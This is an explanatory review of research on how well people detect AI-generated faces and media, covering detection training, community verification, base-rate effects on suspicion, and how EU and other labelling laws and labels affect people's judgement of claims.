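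In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), Gauthier says it is misleading to tell the public that nobody can distinguish AI images from real ones, because some people do it very well. The test supports this for the images it used, but Chow and colleagues chose those images to bring out differences between people. They picked a relatively early generator because it does not fool everyone, and kept pairs on which good performers tended to do well. Average accuracy in the second study, 64.6%, therefore does not indicate how well people would do on other faces. The test does show that the skill exists and that a survey of trust, values and self-rated knowledge could easily miss it.

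Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, has since linked object recognition to people's judgements of faces made with ChatGPT-4o, so the skill may also apply to more than one type of generator.

People with exceptional face recognition, known as super-recognisers, are also better at spotting AI-generated faces. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, but beat a group of motivated, higher-performing volunteers by only 7%. This need not conflict with the results on object recognition, since people who are good at recognising faces also tend to be good at recognising objects.

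Even super-recognisers often fail to spot AI-generated faces. According to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, untrained super-recognisers identified 41% of faces from a later generator, StyleGAN3, and people with typical abilities identified 31%. A new group of super-recognisers reached 64% after brief training.

### Can people learn to do it?

People who misread the clues should benefit from feedback. Dawel, George and colleagues at the Australian National University tested this idea in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (June 2026).

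Earlier training mostly taught people to look for flaws, such as mismatched earrings. Dawel explains in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that this has had limited success, partly because generators make fewer such mistakes and partly because fraudsters may avoid pictures with flaws. The new training focused on general impressions of a face. On average, AI-generated faces are more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

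The 45 participants first took a detection test. Yildirim reports that they then worked through six blocks of 96 tasks. In each task they saw a face, learned whether it was real or AI-generated, and rated it on a quality such as symmetry or attractiveness. The researchers never told them whether more of a quality suggested a real or an AI-generated face, so participants had to work that out. Finally, they took another test with faces that had not appeared in the training.

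In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues describe a test in which participants had to find the one AI-generated face among three. Every participant improved, and accuracy rose from 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, to 80%. That corresponds to an increase in d′ from roughly 0.2 to 1.65, compared with 0.51 for the German audio group, the best in the 2022 survey.

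The team ruled out practice alone as the explanation for the improvement with a separate control study in which people took the test twice. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training with new participants and found similar improvements, and an online version also worked. In *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin quotes the laboratory's director, Jim Tanaka, who put the gain at nearly 30 per cent after less than an hour of training.

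These results explain why people scored near chance on faces in the survey in 2022. The pictures contained usable clues, but people had never had the feedback they needed to learn what the clues meant. They rarely get it in ordinary life, since nobody tells them afterwards which profile pictures were fake.

It is much less clear whether the training would help with newer image models. All the AI-generated faces in the study came from StyleGAN3, so participants may have learned to recognise only that generator's faces. Dawel and colleagues argue, however, that a tendency towards average faces is inherent to generative AI and may therefore outlast any particular flaw. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* goes further and describes this tendency as a feature of current image generators, although the study did not test any of them.

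Someone who had learned to distrust symmetrical, attractive faces might well accept a picture made by a newer system. StyleGAN3 produces portraits that resemble its training photographs, whereas users of newer systems can easily ask for a crooked nose, an odd expression or bad lighting. The ChatGPT-4o faces in Gauthier's study, for example, imitated poor-quality webcam photographs.

Dawel and colleagues acknowledge that the clues may differ for other models. They suggest updating the training images as generators change, but do not yet have evidence that this works. They also do not know how long the benefits last or whether the training helps older adults. A good test would be to train people on faces from one generator and then show them faces from several others, including some that users had deliberately made to look unusual.

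## What did the authors conclude for policy, and does the evidence support it?

Frank et al. conclude that generative AI is here to stay and that researchers and governments should plan for it. They write that perfect technical detection "seems unattainable", so research should ask how to live with generative AI instead of how to avoid it. They want researchers to study how people perceive AI-generated media in different settings, such as news articles and advertisements, and which uses people find acceptable, including whether they would accept automatic summaries of product reviews or chatbots for therapy. They also call on policymakers to regulate generated media proactively, based on scientific evidence about human perception and values, but they do not propose any particular law.

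Members of the team were more specific in two press releases from May 2024. In both, Thorsten Holz feared that people would use AI-generated media to influence that year's European and American elections and called this "a major threat to our democracy". In Koltermann's release, Lea Schönherr warned of phishing emails tailored to each recipient and suggested automated fact-checking as a form of technical support. According to the CASA release, people's media literacy should also keep developing alongside automated detection.

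The survey supports the premise of the policy conclusions, that society cannot rely on people to spot AI-generated media unaided, but it provides much less evidence about what to do instead.

### Detection, media literacy and regulation

Frank and colleagues call for more research on automatic detection in their results section, but in their conclusion they doubt that it can ever be perfect. These positions are compatible, because an imperfect detector can still be useful, for example to choose which posts a moderator should check. However, the team did not test any detectors, so their doubts have to rest on other research, much of which supports them. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, cites studies in which detectors were less accurate on images from new generators, or on images that social media platforms had compressed and resized.

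In Koltermann's release, Schönherr argues that because new AI-generated media are increasingly hard to recognise automatically, what ultimately matters is whether people can judge them properly. But the survey found that people mostly can't, at least from the media alone, so human judgement can only make up for failing detectors if people have other information to use.

The recommendation of media literacy is also hard to reconcile with the survey, in which more media-literate people were not consistently better at the task. The best defence of it is that participants rated their general media skills, which may have little to do with recognising a synthetic face. The Australian training study suggests that people can learn to recognise synthetic faces, at least those from one generator. Media literacy can also mean checking who published a picture and whether anyone else reports the same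 event, which the survey gave participants no chance to do.

So the survey does not show that media literacy is useless, but it gives no reason to expect that general lessons would sharpen people's eyes or ears. The common advice to look for mistakes may not help much either. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, looking for errors was the strategy that participants reported most often. Those who did so were just as inclined as everyone else to believe that a human had made the pictures they liked best. (The researchers had removed obvious defects from the AI-generated pictures, which made this strategy harder to use.)

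Frank and colleagues' conclusions on regulation have less support. They tested no policy and did not ask participants which uses of AI they would accept. In their defence, they call for laws based on scientific evidence and do not claim that one survey supplies all of it. Holz's warning about elections also goes beyond the data. People who can't recognise an AI-generated picture may still distrust the claim that comes with it, and the study did not measure whether the media changed participants' political views.

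### Judging media without context

Participants were looking for fakes, and they judged each item without its source or setting. Frank and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in ordinary life, where nobody warns them, but they call this speculation. Most groups were already near chance, so their overall accuracy could hardly fall much further. More likely, people who aren't looking for fakes would accept more of them and reject fewer real recordings and photographs.

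Context can also help, because a picture online usually comes with an account name, a date and other people's comments. Elmas studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether pictures and videos are real. Some members post items whose origin they know, as a challenge to the others. After 12 hours, a bot turns the comments into a score for how strongly the group believes the item is AI-generated, and publishes the correct answer if the poster has supplied one.

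The group's verdict was right for 72.3% of 285 such posts. It correctly identified 95 of 119 AI-generated items and 111 of 166 real ones, a d′ of about 1.27, compared with 0.51 for the German audio group in the 2022 survey. The comparison is loose because forum members are enthusiasts who can read each other's arguments, and posters choose the items. Most of the 898 challenge posts also could not be scored because they lacked either a confirmed answer or enough comments.

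Individual comments that gave a reason were right less often, about 66% of the time. Elmas suggests that the group does better partly because one member who traces a picture to its source can settle the question for everyone. Only 3.9% of the reasoned comments mentioned such a check, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of discussions did. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nearly all the summaries came from posts by people who did not know the answer, so Elmas could not test whether checking sources made the verdicts more accurate. If it did, platforms would do better to make a picture's origin easy to find than to tell people to look harder. Elmas recommends tools that do this as soon as someone posts a picture.

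The forum also shows that suspicion can lead people to mistake real media for AI-generated media. Members wrongly judged 55 real items to be AI-generated and missed only 24 AI-generated ones, the opposite of the lean towards "human" in 2022. Over the year, the odds that they would misjudge a real item rose by about 16% a month. They also seemed to catch more of the AI-generated items, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly even as they became more suspicious.

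### When fakes are rare

Half of the media in the survey were AI-generated. If the share is much lower in daily life, most of a person's suspicions will be wrong. Take the German audio group, which had the highest accuracy in the survey. These participants did not rate 41.07% of the AI-generated clips as human, nor 23.09% of the real ones. Suppose that someone with the same rates hears 1,000 clips, of which 50 (5%) are AI-generated. This listener would suspect

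50 × 0.4107 ≈ 21 AI-generated clips and

950 × 0.2309 ≈ 219 real clips.

Only 21 of these 240 suspicions, about 9%, would be right. The figure is about 5% at the American rates, hardly better than picking clips at random.

The 5% is an assumption, and some of these "suspicions" were probably answers of "unsure". But much better judges would have the same problem. Someone with no response bias and a d′ of 1.65, the level people reached in the Australian training study, would correctly classify about 80% of each kind of item, but only 17% of their suspicions would be right. Even if an automatic detector correctly classified 95% of each kind, half of its alarms would be false.

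A platform would therefore be unwise to delete posts or accuse people based on one such judgement. But a precaution that takes little effort can be worth taking even if most suspicions are false. For example, a firm can guard against fraud by voice imitation by calling back on a known number before every large transfer, however genuine the voice sounds. Such a rule fits the paper's advice to live with generative AI, since it works even if nobody can hear the difference.

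### Labelling laws

Lawmakers have mainly responded by requiring labels, which tell people that media is AI-generated when they cannot detect it themselves. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises the AI Act's transparency duties, which have applied in the European Union since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, must tell the public when they show deepfakes or publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control.

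*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market longer to introduce the marks, until 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to label media generated before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

Since September 2025, China has required AI providers and the platforms that share their output to label AI-generated media. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) report that the Biden administration tried to introduce rules in the United States similar to Europe's, but that the Trump administration revoked most of Biden's AI safety measures. Some large platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok, have their own policies requiring creators to disclose realistic AI-generated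 media.

A label helps only if someone attaches it and someone else notices it. Labels are often metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, which a screenshot can remove. Fraudsters have no reason to label their work, so these laws do little about the phishing attacks that worried Schönherr. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people, 13 of whom were blind or had low vision, and found that they often overlooked the platforms' labels and relied more on titles and comments.

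### What labels do to people's judgement

Four of the survey's eight authors later helped to test labels for AI-generated images in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The 1,354 participants, from the United States and the European Union, read 24 simulated social media posts and decided whether the claim in each was true. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI-generated image, and a third saw labelling that was wrong on one in three posts.

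Labels slightly helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as lawmakers would want. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41.

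The researchers had told participants that the labels marked images that might be AI-generated, so a brief explanation was not enough to prevent the misunderstanding. People also kept relying on labels when many were wrong, so false claims with unlabelled AI-generated images became more convincing. This gives anyone spreading misinformation a reason to avoid having their images labelled. Even so, about three quarters of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

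How much these side effects matter depends on what people see online. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts that paired a true claim with an AI-generated image, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. If true posts with AI-generated images are rare online, treating a label as a warning does less harm than in the experiment. The extra trust in human-made images is more worrying, because real photographs with misleading captions remain a common form of misinformation.

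Earlier research gives mixed support for this second effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make items without warnings seem more credible, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. That finding concerns warnings about disputed content, however, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of AI labels on news headlines that found no such effect.

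Labels can also lower people's opinion of the media that carry them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. A 2026 experiment by Yang, Liu, He and Chu had a less clear result. According to *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, they showed 276 people a product page for a power bank or a perfume. An "AI-generated" mark made the power bank page seem less authentic, but the effect was not statistically significant across both products. Once the researchers allowed for perceived authenticity, the mark slightly increased people's intention to buy. A "human-generated" mark had no significant effect on perceived authenticity.

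Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend explaining clearly that a label describes how an image was made, not whether the claim is true, and keeping other safeguards, such as removing misinformation. They do not conclude that platforms should give up on labels. They also suggest certifying authentic material, as YouTube does when metadata confirm that a video came from a camera. They did not test certification, and it could have a similar side effect if people came to distrust genuine photographs that lack a certificate.
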